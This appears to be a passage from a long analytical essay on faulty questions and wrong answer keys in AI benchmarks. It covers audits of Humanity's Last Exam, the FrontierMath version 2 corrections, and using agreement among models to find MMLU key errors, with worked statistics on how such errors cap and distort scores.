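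The highest reachable score is what a perfect solver would get. If a perfect solver gets no credit on faulty questions, that score is 1 − f′, or 58% in this example. Some faults lower it less. When a question has two reasonable readings, a perfect solver might choose the one that matches the answer key half the time. If all the faulty questions were like this, the highest reachable score would be 79%.

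This limit has little effect while scores are far below it. *TamilEOT* (2026), a dataset for detecting when a Tamil speaker on the telephone has finished talking, estimates that about 97.1% of its test labels are correct. A model that scored much higher would have to be agreeing with the labellers' mistakes. The best model scores 86.1%, so label errors aren't yet what limits its score. Label errors matter more on Humanity's Last Exam, where *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that models scored an average of 7 to 10 points higher on a corrected version.

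A model can score higher than a perfect solver would by matching wrong answer keys, so a score near the perfect solver's doesn't prove that the model is nearly perfect. On the ImageNet half of ImageNet-Hard, a perfect solver would score about 68%, and the best of Guo's 103 models scored 62.5%. Only about half of that model's errors were on images with no correct accepted answer, which implies that it got credit on roughly two in five of those images. Guo then scored it strictly against the objects that people had found in each picture, leaving out pictures with no ImageNet object. Its accuracy on the remaining images rose by only one point, from 64.3% to 65.3%, because the credit it lost for matching wrong keys nearly offset the credit it gained for correct answers previously marked wrong. A builder therefore can't find a model's true accuracy by dividing its score by the perfect solver's.

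### Why expected failures go unexamined

The formula also gives the chance that a question is faulty once a particular model has failed it. If 5% of the questions in an unfiltered test are faulty and a model solves 99% of the sound ones, a question it fails has an 83% chance of being faulty and is worth checking. If the model solves only 2% of the sound questions, that chance is still about 5%, so the failure gives almost no reason to suspect the question.

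People who run hard tests expect models to fail, so they take a low score as confirmation that the test is as hard as they intended. Checking why a model failed one question may take an expert several hours, and the most likely explanation is that the model wasn't good enough. The builder also has little incentive to look for faults, since removing each one makes the test smaller and perhaps easier.

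To show that an answer key is wrong, a checker needs a correct solution that contradicts it. If no model can solve a question and few people understand it, the contributor's solution may be the only serious attempt. A model might even have produced the right answer, but the scoring program would have counted it as one of hundreds of failures.

On an easy test, failures are rare enough that researchers can inspect each one. For *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) inspected every question that at least one leading model got wrong on fifteen older benchmarks where models already did well. One question stated that there were 14 bags of cookies, asked how many bags someone had, and gave the answer as 2. On most of the fifteen benchmarks, faulty questions accounted for more than half of the models' failures. Kelly and colleagues similarly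 examined all 385 prompts in Humanity's First Exam that any of the 18 models answered incorrectly.

Inspecting only the questions that models fail also misses ambiguous questions that every model interprets the same way as the answer key. Vendrow and colleagues therefore describe their counts as lower bounds. These hidden faults distort scores less than the ones that make models fail, and a filter that drops questions models answer correctly would remove them anyway.

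Statistical methods for finding faulty questions also work better when some models succeed. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, flag questions on which success doesn't correlate with success on the rest of the test. Experts checked the 50 most suspicious questions from each of nine benchmarks, and in the best case 84% were flawed. But if every model fails a question, its results can't correlate with anything. Land and Bikel's method, which flags questions on which better models are less likely to match the key, has the same limitation, so they had to leave out the 27 questions that every generative model failed and inspect them separately.

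Land and Bikel's method also needs many models. Among the 100 questions it ranked most suspicious, about 98% were mislabelled when it used all 114 models and 71% when it used seven. It can go wrong when the strongest models make the same mistake. It flagged six questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Land and Bikel assumed the keys to these questions were correct because experts had validated them. Weak models seemed to guess on these questions, while strong ones chose the same plausible wrong answer.

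The wrong answers themselves are useful evidence, but most scoring systems record each one only as a zero. *From Small to Large* (2026) describes 107 medical questions that all twelve of its models got wrong. In the three it reproduces, the models agreed on an answer that differed from the key. One question referred to a missing figure, another had a key that was arguably wrong, and in the third the option marked correct was garbled. No clinician had reviewed the questions, so the paper recommends checking them and doesn't call them confirmed errors.

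When selecting questions, a builder can check whether the models that failed a question gave the same answer. If six models from different companies fail it with six different answers, the question may be very hard or badly worded. If all six give the same answer, either they share a misconception or the key is wrong, and an expert should solve the question without seeing the key before it goes into the test. This check takes almost no work to set up, because the builder has already collected the answers to filter the questions.

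## Re-examining questions with experts: Humanity's Last Exam

When the organisers built Humanity's Last Exam, they gave reviewers about five minutes per question and didn't require them to verify the answers. Three groups have since rechecked the questions. FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI agents for scientific work, audited the chemistry and biology questions in July 2025. The exam's makers replied with their own audits, and in February 2026 a team at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, published a corrected version of the whole exam. The three groups' estimates of how many questions are faulty range from about 15% to well over a quarter.

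### The chemistry and biology audit

FutureHouse examined the exam's 321 text-only questions in the two subjects. According to Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, FutureHouse used its literature-search agent, Crow, and some independent experts to compare the official answers with peer-reviewed research. The research directly contradicted around 30% of the answers and supported around 50%. The remaining 20% or so were "nuanced", because the verdict depended on how one interpreted the question.

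The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* puts the share of wrong answers at about 29%, which would be 93 questions. It also reports that FutureHouse released a smaller, vetted set called HLE Bio/Chem Gold.

The audit covered all the text-only questions in these subjects, so sampling error is a minor concern. How the nuanced answers are classified matters much more, since counting them as faulty would raise the error rate from 30% to 50%. An official answer that contradicts the literature isn't necessarily wrong, because papers can be mistaken or out of date. FutureHouse was also partly demonstrating its own product.

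Some of the questions are hard to defend, though. One asks which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a percentage of all terrestrial matter, and the official answer is oganesson. In the Hacker News thread *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong*, Metacelsus cites this as an example of question writers aiming for "gotchas" instead of depth.

Oganesson, element 118, is below radon in the noble gas column of the periodic table. Physicists first made it in 2002, producing one or two atoms at most, each of which lasted less than a thousandth of a second. The contributor presumably reasoned that nothing could be rarer. But for practically all of 2002 there was no oganesson on Earth. Chemists also expect it to be solid at room temperature and fairly reactive, so it may not be a noble gas. Someone who takes "terrestrial matter" to mean natural matter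 will answer radon and be marked wrong. If the panel models also answered radon, their failure helped the question get into the exam.

Ríos traces the high error rate to the rule that questions had to defeat the leading models. This is plausible. If 8% of the submitted questions were faulty and the models solved 80% of the sound ones, about 30% of the surviving questions would be faulty before any human review.

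### The makers' reply

Before FutureHouse's audit, Phan and colleagues ran a bug bounty, a public programme for reporting faulty questions, until 21 March 2025. They then removed every correctly reported error, along with questions whose answers were easy to find online, and replaced some of the removed questions from a reserve. This reduced the public exam from 2,700 questions to its final 2,500 in April. FutureHouse published its audit more than three months later, so the faults it found were presumably still there after the bounty.

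*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, the *Nature* version of the exam's paper, reports a lower error rate. Before the release, the makers audited two samples of 200 questions each, recruiting students from top American universities to solve the questions in full. When a student flagged an error, the student, the organisers and the question's author discussed it until they agreed.

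In the first audit, the questions that tended to be imprecise included open-ended ones, ones that relied on rounded numbers, and ones from contributors whose submissions had mostly been rejected. The makers removed or revised similar questions, then audited a new sample. They estimated from this process that experts would disagree with 15.4% of the public exam's answers.

With 200 questions, sampling error alone gives this estimate a margin of about five percentage points either way. Phan and colleagues report in their preprint that the samples had 300 questions, which would reduce the margin to about four. No whole number of errors out of 200 or 300 comes to 15.4%, so the makers must have left some questions out of the count or adjusted it.

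After FutureHouse published its results, the benchmark's makers organised a separate review of biology, chemistry and health questions. Several experts looked at each question, and its author could respond. The disagreement rate was about 18%. When the makers counted a question as faulty if even one expert dissented, the rate rose to 25%. They consider this method and result close to FutureHouse's.

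They make three arguments for their lower figure:

- **One reviewer can miss something.** In several cases, a single reviewer knew of a decades-old paper or a basic concept that confirmed an answer, and the others didn't.
- **Some answers come from laboratory experience.** The makers wanted questions based on contributors' own experiments, which outsiders often can't verify from published papers.
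- **Some questions ask for the best available option.** Reviewers who looked for independent support for an answer sometimes misunderstood that they only had to compare the choices.

The argument for several reviewers is the strongest, but the makers' procedure has its own bias, because contributors who could win prize money and co-authorship of the paper for their questions helped decide whether those questions were wrong. The argument from laboratory experience is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of every answer as "unambiguous and easily verifiable". If only a contributor's unpublished work supports an answer, neither a reviewer nor the makers can distinguish rare knowledge from a mistake. The last argument can apply only to the multiple-choice questions, which make up 24% of the exam.

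The makers also say that 15.4% is in line with other well-known benchmarks. But one of those is SNLI, which uses everyday sentence pairs that reasonable people often disagree about, and a closed-ended expert exam should leave less room for disagreement.

As Phan and colleagues had planned, the makers responded to the criticism with HLE-Rolling, a separate version they update with corrections and new questions. They expect researchers to switch to it when models approach the original exam's "noise ceiling", the score at which faulty questions prevent further improvement.

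### How Alibaba's team checked the whole exam

HLE-Verified, the corrected exam from Zhai and colleagues, covers all subjects and includes repaired items. The team split each item into the question, the official answer and the contributor's worked solution (the rationale). Models see only the question and are scored only against the answer, so a bad rationale doesn't directly affect scores. But it can reveal that the answer is wrong or that the contributor made an unstated assumption.

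In the first stage, the team looked for questions that it could keep unchanged:

1. Outside experts judged whether the question, answer and rationale were each valid, and wrote short notes.
2. Several leading models attempted each question eight times. A model extracted their final answers and compared them with the official one, allowing for differences in format and rounding.
3. Alibaba's own reviewers weighed the experts' judgements and the models' results. They accepted a question only if they found no problem with its wording or answer and no serious ambiguity.

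Experts could re-examine a question if strong models consistently failed it, but those failures didn't decide the outcome. The team also didn't treat agreement among the models as proof that an answer was correct. It accepted 668 questions at this stage, or 27% of the exam.

The second stage was for questions that seemed faulty but repairable. Two independent expert teams proposed corrections, starting with the question, then the solution, then the answer. They had to keep each question's original purpose, and marked the question as unrepairable if they couldn't. Models generated further corrections. Alibaba's reviewers then chose one version or combined several, and the repaired question went through another check. This produced 1,143 revised questions, or 46% of the exam.

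The team listed the remaining 689 questions, 28% of the exam, as uncertain. For each question, it recorded the source of the doubt and the kind of specialist who might resolve it. Some were uncertain because the second stage covered only mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science.

Only 27% of the exam's questions passed unchanged, but the other 73% were not all faulty. Most of these were well posed, and about half had valid official answers. Their rationales were the weakest part, with more invalid than valid. Many of the 1,143 revisions therefore corrected an explanation that has no effect on a model's score.

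Zhai and colleagues sorted the faults into 19 categories:

| Part | Categories | Typical faults | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 5 | Ambiguity, false facts, missing information, bad notation | A chemistry question gave the wrong molecular masses, so its equation had no solution |
| Rationale | 10 | Circular reasoning, contradictory steps, missing conditions | A database solution ignored a restriction in the question and reached the wrong cost |
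| Answer | 4 | Incorrect, incomplete or too vague to check | A medical answer placed the cause of an eye-muscle palsy in the wrong part of the brain |

Most faults in the answers were incorrect answers, from 71% in chemistry to 97% in biology and medicine. Faults in the questions varied more. In computer science, 95% were errors of notation or terminology, while in physics the most common problem was ambiguous or contradictory wording. The categories for rationales are less reliable, because the paper defines one of the most common as a conflict with established facts but later describes it as missing information.

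### One correction in full

A computer science question about speculative decoding shows how hard it can be to correct an answer. Language models normally produce one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and this is slow when the model is large. In speculative decoding, a smaller "draft" model proposes several tokens and the large "target" model checks them together. The system accepts a proposed token t with probability

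r = min(1, P_target(t) / P_draft(t))

where the two values of P are the probabilities that the models gave the token. If the draft model gave it 0.5 and the target model 0.4, the system accepts it 80% of the time.

The exam question describes a sanity check that uses the same model in both roles, and asks for the expected acceptance rate. The two probabilities are then identical for every token, so r = 1 and the system should accept every token. But the official answer was a rate below 1. The contributor reasoned that graphics processors use different routines for matrix-vector and matrix-matrix multiplication, and that these routines give slightly different results.

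Zhai and colleagues changed the answer to exactly 1, because the numerical differences come from the hardware, not the algorithm. This is the standard theoretical answer and probably the better one. But the contributor's answer was also reasonable. If small numerical differences turn the probabilities into 0.500 and 0.499, the system will accept the token 99.8% of the time, so an engineer who had run this check might well have seen a rate just under 1.

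The fault labels for this item cover only the rationale and the answer, so the team apparently did not change the question's wording. If so, solvers can still be marked wrong for a defensible answer, though not the same solvers as before. Adding "assuming exact arithmetic" to the question would have been a better repair.

Other corrections are much harder to dispute. One mathematics question asked for the dimension of a space of differential forms, as a formula in n. Checking small values of n showed that the official formula was wrong and the correct one was n(n + 1)/2.

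### What the corrections did to scores

Zhai and colleagues tested models on the text-only questions, before and after correction, and averaged five attempts per question. In the table, "revised questions" are those where the team changed the question or the answer, excluding those where it changed only the rationale. Scores are percentages.

| Model | Full set, original | Full set, corrected | Revised questions, original | Revised questions, corrected |
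|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19.0 | 48.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14.4 | 52.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0 | 38.8 | 14.2 | 48.2 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0 | 38.2 | 14.2 | 48.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 7.9 | 47.5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9 | 29.0 | 8.3 | 43.1 |

Scores rose by 8 to 12 points on the full set and by 30 to 40 points on the revised questions. Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-Max-Thinking have identical original scores in both columns, which may be a copying error. The gain reported for the Qwen model in the paper's text implies an original score of about 29.3%.

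Apart from breaking that tie, the revision didn't change the ranking on the full set, but it did narrow some of the gaps. Gemini's lead over GPT-5.2, for example, fell from 7.1 points to 4.9. On the revised questions alone, GPT-5.2 moved from third place to first. Both versions of the full set put the same model first, but the original was misleading about how far apart the models were and how much of the exam they could do.

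The two sets of gains also indicate how many questions had a significant fault. If scores on the unrevised questions stayed the same, dividing the gain on the full set by the gain on the revised questions gives the share of questions that were revised. That share is 26% for five of the seven models, and 24% and 29% for the other two. The team therefore changed the question or answer for roughly a quarter of the text-only exam.

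When the exam came out, these corrections would have added at most about two points to the score of a model that could solve 8% of the sound questions.

### Confidence as a sign of a faulty question

The exam's standard instructions require a model to state its confidence in each answer, from 0% to 100%. Zhai and colleagues used these ratings to test whether faulty wording lowers a model's stated confidence. They compared each model's average confidence on the questions they had flagged for faulty wording, before and after the repair. It rose for every model, by 1.8 to 11.1 points. Across the full set, where most questions were the same in both versions, average confidence hardly changed.

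Comparing two versions of the same question is a sensible design, because models are also less confident on questions that are simply hard. Still, a repair that adds missing information can make a question easier as well as clearer, and either change could raise confidence. The result is also an average, and the paper doesn't report how many faulty questions an auditor would find by checking, say, the tenth of the exam with the lowest confidence, or how many sound questions that tenth would include. With a shift of only two points, low confidence may be a poor way to find faulty questions.

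A useful sign of a wrong answer key is high confidence in an answer that the scorer marks as wrong. Low confidence can't reveal a wrong key, because the model has no access to the key and will be equally confident whether the key is right or wrong.

The calibration results are consistent with this. Calibration error measures the gap between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right, so a model that claims 80% confidence and gets 20% of its answers right has a gap of 60 points. On the revised questions, the corrections lowered GPT-5.2's calibration error from 63 to 28 and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 70 to 28. Much of the apparent overconfidence on these questions came from scoring good answers as wrong.

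An auditor could therefore check the wording first on questions where models have unusually low confidence, and the answer key first on questions where several models contradict it with high confidence. The standard evaluation already records these confidence figures.

### How far to trust the corrected exam

Alibaba develops the Qwen models, and Zhai's co-authors include members of the Qwen team. The exam's scores help sell models, so a developer has an interest in which questions are kept and what their answers are. The published scores show no obvious sign of favouritism. Qwen3-Max-Thinking gained 8.2 points on the full set, a smaller gain than four of the other six models made, and it didn't overtake any of the six. An auditor without a model in the ranking would still be better.

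The use of models in the repairs is a more serious concern. The paper says that experts made the final decisions and that models provided only supporting evidence. But its appendix includes a prompt that tells a model, "You are the final adjudicator", and asks it to choose among proposed repairs. Another prompt gives a model the earlier responses to a question and asks for the correct answer. The experts may have reviewed all of this output carefully, but the paper doesn't say how often they overruled it, or how often the two expert teams agreed before Alibaba's reviewers stepped in.

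The scores are somewhat worrying. If the revised questions make up 26% of the full set, Grok 4.1 Fast must have scored about 24% on the rest of the exam, compared with 43% on the revised questions after correction. GPT-5.2 scored about 40% on the rest and 52% on the revised questions. Gemini 3 Pro scored almost the same on both, with 48% on the rest and 49% on the revised questions.

These differences could have innocent explanations. The rest of the exam includes the uncertain questions, whose uncorrected faults pull the scores down. The revised questions were also probably easier than average, because experts could repair only those they could solve. But the same pattern would appear if some of the new answers were just what most models tend to say. Specialists could help distinguish these explanations by solving a random sample of the revised questions without seeing the old answer, the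 new one or any model's response.

The 689 uncertain questions also leave a wide range for the exam's true error rate. The share of questions with a fault in the wording or answer is between about a quarter, if the uncertain ones are all sound, and a little over half, if they are all faulty. Neither extreme is likely, though the lower end could be somewhat lower because some of the revisions fixed only notation. In engineering, the humanities and several smaller subjects, Zhai and colleagues couldn't judge the answer's validity for about two-thirds to three-quarters of the questions that failed the first stage. We therefore know very little about the exam's quality in these subjects.

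### Why audits of one exam disagree

The audits differ in which questions they covered, who judged them and what they counted as a fault.

| Audit | Questions | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makers, before release | Samples of 200 from the whole exam | Error agreed with the author | 15.4% |
| Makers, later review | Biology, chemistry and health | Disagreement after several reviews and a reply from the author | About 18% |
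| The same review, stricter rule | Biology, chemistry and health | At least one expert dissented | 25% |
| FutureHouse | 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions | Published research contradicted the answer | About 29% |
| HLE-Verified | All 2,500 | Any fault in the question, answer or rationale | 46% revised, 28% uncertain |

The rule for combining reviewers' judgements can greatly change the estimated share of faulty questions, even when everyone reviews the same ones. Suppose 15% of an exam is faulty, and each reviewer independently catches 60% of the faulty questions and wrongly rejects 5% of the sound ones. A single reviewer would flag about 13% of the exam. With three reviewers, at least two would flag 10% of the questions, and at least one would flag 26%. None of these figures matches the true rate of 15%, and the last is the highest partly because it includes every question that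 any reviewer wrongly rejected.

This supports the makers' claim that FutureHouse's figure is sensitive to method. In their own review, changing the rule accounted for 7 of the 11 percentage points between 18% and 29%. Differences in the evidence each audit's reviewers accepted probably explain some of the rest. Reviewers who rely on a literature search will tend to reject answers based on unpublished experiments, while authors who can reply will sometimes persuade reviewers to accept them.

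HLE-Verified's results for biology and medicine are closer to FutureHouse's figure than to the makers'. Of the questions in that category that failed the first stage, 38% had a wrong official answer. The share that passed isn't broken down by subject, but if it was about 27%, as in the exam as a whole, then about 28% of all the biology and medicine questions had a wrong answer. The comparison is rough because the two audits covered different sets of questions. But the teams worked separately and used different methods, so the makers' 18% looks somewhat low.

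The 15.4% estimate for the whole exam is probably too low as well. Students had to solve questions chosen to be at the limit of expert knowledge, and those who couldn't solve one had little basis for rejecting its answer. The larger audit is more consistent with a figure of around a quarter, although some of its corrections could be disputed.

### Scores in 2026

By mid-2026, the best models were answering about half of the exam correctly. ddxgz's *Frontier Model Benchmarks Need Maintenance, Audits, and Rolling Updates* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 49.8% without tools and 57.9% with them. Stronger models have come out since, so the top score in late 2026 is probably higher. The reported scores appear to be for the original 2,500 questions, because developers still quote scores on "HLE" without naming a corrected version.

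At this level, the faulty questions greatly reduce the remaining room for improvement. If 15.4% of the answers are wrong, a perfect solver would score about 85%. If a quarter are wrong, it would score about 75%. A model at 58% would then be 17 to 27 points below a perfect solver, rather than 42. These limits are approximate because models sometimes match a wrong answer.

It also matters more which version a score comes from. GPT-5.2's 43.3% on the corrected text-only set is higher than Gemini 3 Pro's 40.4% on the original, even though Gemini did better on both versions. Anyone reporting a score should therefore name the version and say whether it includes questions with images and whether the model could use tools.

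Researchers who distrust the repairs could use only the 668 questions that Alibaba's team accepted unchanged. The answers to these questions are probably the most reliable in the exam, but the set is likely easier than the original because it includes only questions whose answers experts could confirm.

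## Using stronger models to find errors: FrontierMath and MMLU

Many of the people who audited Humanity's Last Exam couldn't solve the questions they were checking. A model that can solve them is a cheaper and sometimes better auditor. In 2026, Epoch AI used AI models to look for errors in its own FrontierMath, and two researchers compared twelve models' answers with MMLU's answer key. Both projects found many real errors. The method is much less reliable on questions selected because models fail them.

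### FrontierMath from launch to version 2

Most FrontierMath problems were not first tested against models, with Tier 4 a partial exception, so adversarial selection explains few of the benchmark's errors. When it launched in November 2024, no model scored above 2%, and expert mathematicians had reviewed every problem for correctness and ambiguity. A second review of a random subsample found errors in about 1 problem in 20. Besiroglu and colleagues described this rate as comparable to ImageNet's, and said they were expanding both the reviews and the rewards for reporting errors.

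For a while, corrections came a few at a time. The changelog of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists three in January 2026. One fixed a grader that had rejected correct answers to a Tier 4 problem, and another fixed an error in the statement of a different Tier 4 problem. The third fixed the statement of a public sample problem. Several models had been answering 281718171540, which was correct for the problem as written but didn't match the answer key.

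On 11 May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed most of the flags were valid and promised new scores after a thorough human review. It released version 2 on 12 June. The changelog of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* gives these counts:

| | Problems in version 1 | Corrected | Removed | Problems in version 2 | Share with errors |
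|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 | 43% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 | 38% |
| All | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 | 42% |

A third of 350 is about 117, so roughly 30 or more of the 147 problems with errors weren't flagged as fatally flawed in May. Some of their errors may have been minor.

The final figure of 42% is eight times the 2024 estimate. If the two figures describe similar problems, the second reviewers noticed only about one faulty problem in eight. Some of the gap may come from problems that Epoch AI added after the launch, or from small errors that the reviewers would have let pass, but missed errors probably explain most of it. Solving one of these problems independently can take a specialist days. Reading the author's solution is much quicker, but a wrong step that looked right to the author will often look right to the reviewer too.

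FrontierMath's error rate is also higher than most estimates for Humanity's Last Exam, which did filter its questions against models. The comparison is loose because errors are easier to demonstrate in mathematics than in fields such as medicine, and the audits counted different things. Still, even without an adversarial filter, a benchmark can end up with many faulty questions if they are so hard that few people can check them.

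Outsiders had little chance of finding the errors. OpenAI commissioned and owns the 300 problems at the core of FrontierMath. According to *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch AI can't share them without OpenAI's written permission. Only twelve problems are public. Secrecy keeps the problems out of other developers' training data, but it prevents the kind of independent audit that FutureHouse and Alibaba carried out on Humanity's Last Exam.

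### What the corrections did to scores

GPT-5.5's score on Tier 4 reportedly rose from 35% on version 1 to 73% on version 2. Epoch AI scores models on the private problems. Tier 4 had 48 of these before the update and 41 after it, so the scores correspond to 17 and 30 problems solved.

Removing seven faulty problems explains little of the rise, because 17 correct answers out of the remaining 41 problems is only 41%. The model solved at least 13 problems that it hadn't got credit for before, but Epoch AI had corrected only 12. At least one gain must therefore have come from an unchanged problem, presumably because a model's answers vary from run to run.

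If most of the other gains came from corrected problems, GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of those and only about 60% of the unchanged ones. This is a guess, since the totals don't show which problems it solved, but it is plausible because an AI reviewer is most likely to find errors in problems it can more or less solve. Problems still too hard for it may contain errors that nobody has found yet.

The errors also made the remaining room for improvement in Tiers 1–3 look larger than it was. Tech Jack Solutions gives a version 1 score of 52% for GPT-5.5 Pro, though it warns that nobody had confirmed whether Epoch AI or OpenAI ran the test. If the faulty problems gave no credit, a perfect solver would have scored about 57%, so GPT-5.5 Pro may have solved around nine-tenths of the sound problems. This is an upper estimate, because some of the faulty problems probably did give credit.

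Before the audit, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* examined how many of the problems models could solve at all. In 32 runs of GPT-5, the share of problems solved at least once appeared to level off below 50%. Counting every run of every model raised the share to 57%, and Epoch AI estimated that it would stay below 70% even with many more runs. Many of the problems that no model ever solved were probably faulty, although at the time the results seemed to reflect how hard the mathematics was.

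Corrections can change rankings as well as scores. A question that every model fails lowers all the scores equally, but once it is corrected only some models will solve it. The January fixes are a small example. Regrading the first Tier 4 problem, which was worth 2.1 points, gave credit to five leaderboard entries (GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro and three settings of GPT-5.2), all from OpenAI. For the misstated problem, Epoch AI reran every model that had scored above 10%, and only GPT-5.2 Pro and one setting of GPT-5.2 solved the corrected version.

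Mixing versions distorts a comparison far more. Gemini 3 Pro scored 19% on version 1 of Tier 4, 16 points behind GPT-5.5's reported 35%. Comparing that 19% with GPT-5.5's score on version 2 would widen the gap to 54 points.

### Twelve models against MMLU's answer key

MMLU makes a useful contrast, because nobody selected its questions for defeating models.

In a preprint dated 1 December 2026, Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder ran twelve models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, on 5,406 MMLU questions. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports that all twelve gave the same answer on 69 questions where the key had a different one. The researchers could settle all but six of these disputes. The key was wrong in all 63 settled cases, and the models' shared answer was right in 61. Of the other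 two questions, one had no fully correct option, and on the other experts chose an answer that differed from both the key's and the models'.

One of the questions was what happens to US net exports and gross domestic product (GDP) when someone imports a Chinese-made entertainment system. According to the answer key, both fall. All twelve models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same, which is the answer an economics textbook would give. The purchase adds to consumption and subtracts the same amount from net exports, so the two cancel out.

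*Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) introduced MMLU-Redux, a set of MMLU questions re-annotated by experts, and estimated that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contained errors, including unclear wording as well as wrong answer keys. Of the 63 wrong keys that the twelve models exposed, 34 were already known from that review and 29 were new.

MMLU-Redux had corrected 85 of the keys in Yue and Vance's comparison, but the models all agreed on a different answer for only 34 of them. A check that relied on such agreement would have missed the other 51, or 60%, because at least one model gave the wrong key's answer or the models' answers differed from one another.

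The overlap gives a rough estimate of how many wrong keys there are in total. Ecologists do something similar when they catch and mark fish, then see how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. If MMLU-Redux's experts had looked at all 5,406 questions, and the two methods found errors independently, the estimate would be

85 × 63 / 34 ≈ 158 wrong keys, or 2.9% of the questions.

Together the two methods found 114 errors. The real total is probably higher than 158, because obvious errors are easy for both people and models to find, so their findings overlap more than they would by chance.

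### When agreement is evidence against a key

How much a unanimous objection tells an auditor depends on how often models unanimously object to keys that are right. Call a question flagged if the models agree on an answer other than the key's. Let w be the share of wrong keys in the test, t the chance that a question with a wrong key gets flagged, and u the chance that a question with a right key does. Then

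share of flagged keys that are wrong = wt / [wt + (1 − w)u]

Take a test of 1,000 questions with 200 wrong keys, and models that flag 60% of them. They also flag 5% of the 800 right keys. That makes 120 correct flags and 40 false ones, so a flagged key is wrong 75% of the time. The result changes a lot with u:

| Right keys that models flag | False flags | Correct flags | Chance that a flagged key is wrong |
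|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 1 | 120 | 99% |
| 5% | 40 | 120 | 75% |
| 20% | 160 | 120 | 43% |
| 40% | 320 | 120 | 27% |

On MMLU, u, the share of correct keys that the models flagged, was only about one in a thousand, even if the key is right in all six unresolved disputes. Models rarely fail MMLU questions, so it is rare for several to fail the same one.

Adversarial selection raises u because it removes the questions that models get right and keeps the ones on which they share a wrong answer. Suppose a panel of models agrees on a wrong answer for 5% of the sound questions in a pool, fails without agreeing on 7.5%, and gets the rest right. A builder who keeps only the failures keeps 12.5% of the sound questions, and the panel shares a wrong answer on 40% of those (5 out of every 12.5). If the same panel then audits the test, the last row of the table applies. A flagged key is wrong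 27% of the time, compared with 20% for a question picked at random, so the models' agreement helps the auditor very little.

Results from difficult tests suggest that shared mistakes are common on them. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) compared eight candidate answers to each question. On three ordinary medical tests, all eight agreed on more than half of the questions, and the unanimous answer differed from the key 13% to 22% of the time. On MedXpertQA, an expert-level test, all eight agreed on 29% of the questions, and 79% of those unanimous answers differed from the key, or 23% of the whole test. If 5% of MedXpertQA's keys were wrong, those errors could explain at most about a fifth of these disagreements. However, the eight answers seem to have come from one model at a time, so they should share more mistakes than answers from different companies' models would.

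Different models also make many of the same mistakes. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) compared three models on MMStar, a set of 1,500 questions about images. When two of them were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 64–74% of the time, compared with 26–27% when the pairing of questions was shuffled. The three models unanimously disagreed with the answer key on 134 questions, some of which had only two usable answers. The paper calls these questions candidates for review, not errors.

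But leading models don't always agree. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) reports that pairs of models scoring above 60% gave different answers to 16–38% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, the harder version of MMLU. It found similar disagreement on GPQA. Agreement among many models can therefore still be informative, even on a filtered test.

In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models failed the same 160 MMLU-Pro questions. Each question had nine wrong options, so if the models had picked among them at random, about 23% would have chosen the most popular one. On seven questions, at least 36 models chose the same wrong answer, and six of those seven had either a wrong key or more than one correct option. For most of the 160, though, the key was right. When every model fails a question, that is therefore weak evidence against its key, but the evidence is much stronger if nearly all of them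 choose the same wrong answer.

Two models that guess among four options will often agree by luck, but two models that both answer 281718171540 must have done the same calculation or made the same mistake in it. Agreement among a few models on one of FrontierMath's numerical answers may therefore be better evidence than agreement among a dozen on a multiple-choice letter.

Humanity's Last Exam offers a small test of how such disputes turn out on an adversarial benchmark. Theoria, a system that certifies a solution only after checking its reasoning step by step, certified 105 answers to questions from the exam, nine of which contradicted the key. *Theoria* (2026) put these nine disputes to four model judges under two conditions. The judgments consistently favoured Theoria's answer in two disputes, favoured the key in one, and were ambiguous in six. The paper concludes that Theoria clearly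 erred in at most one of the nine. This is too generous, since an ambiguous result doesn't mean that Theoria was right, and models were judging questions chosen because earlier models had failed them. On MMLU, by comparison, people resolved 63 of 69 disputes, and all 63 went against the key.

### The circularity objection

An audit that starts from the answers models flag as wrong finds the errors that lower models' scores. If the answer key contains the same mistake that models make, they don't flag it and the error stays. The corrected benchmark therefore gives models credit for their correct answers but also for some of their mistakes.

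The bias can be large even when every correction is right. For example, a test might have 1,000 questions, 900 with correct answer keys and 100 with wrong ones. A model answers 720 of the 900 correctly. Among the 100 with wrong keys, its answer differs from the key on 70, and 56 of those answers are correct. On the other 30, it gives the same wrong answer as the key.

| | Right keys | Wrong keys that models dispute | Wrong keys that match the model's mistake | Score |
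|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original key | 720 | 0 | 30 | 75.0% |
| After correcting the disputed keys | 720 | 56 | 30 | 80.6% |
| After correcting all the keys | 720 | 56 | 0 | 77.6% |

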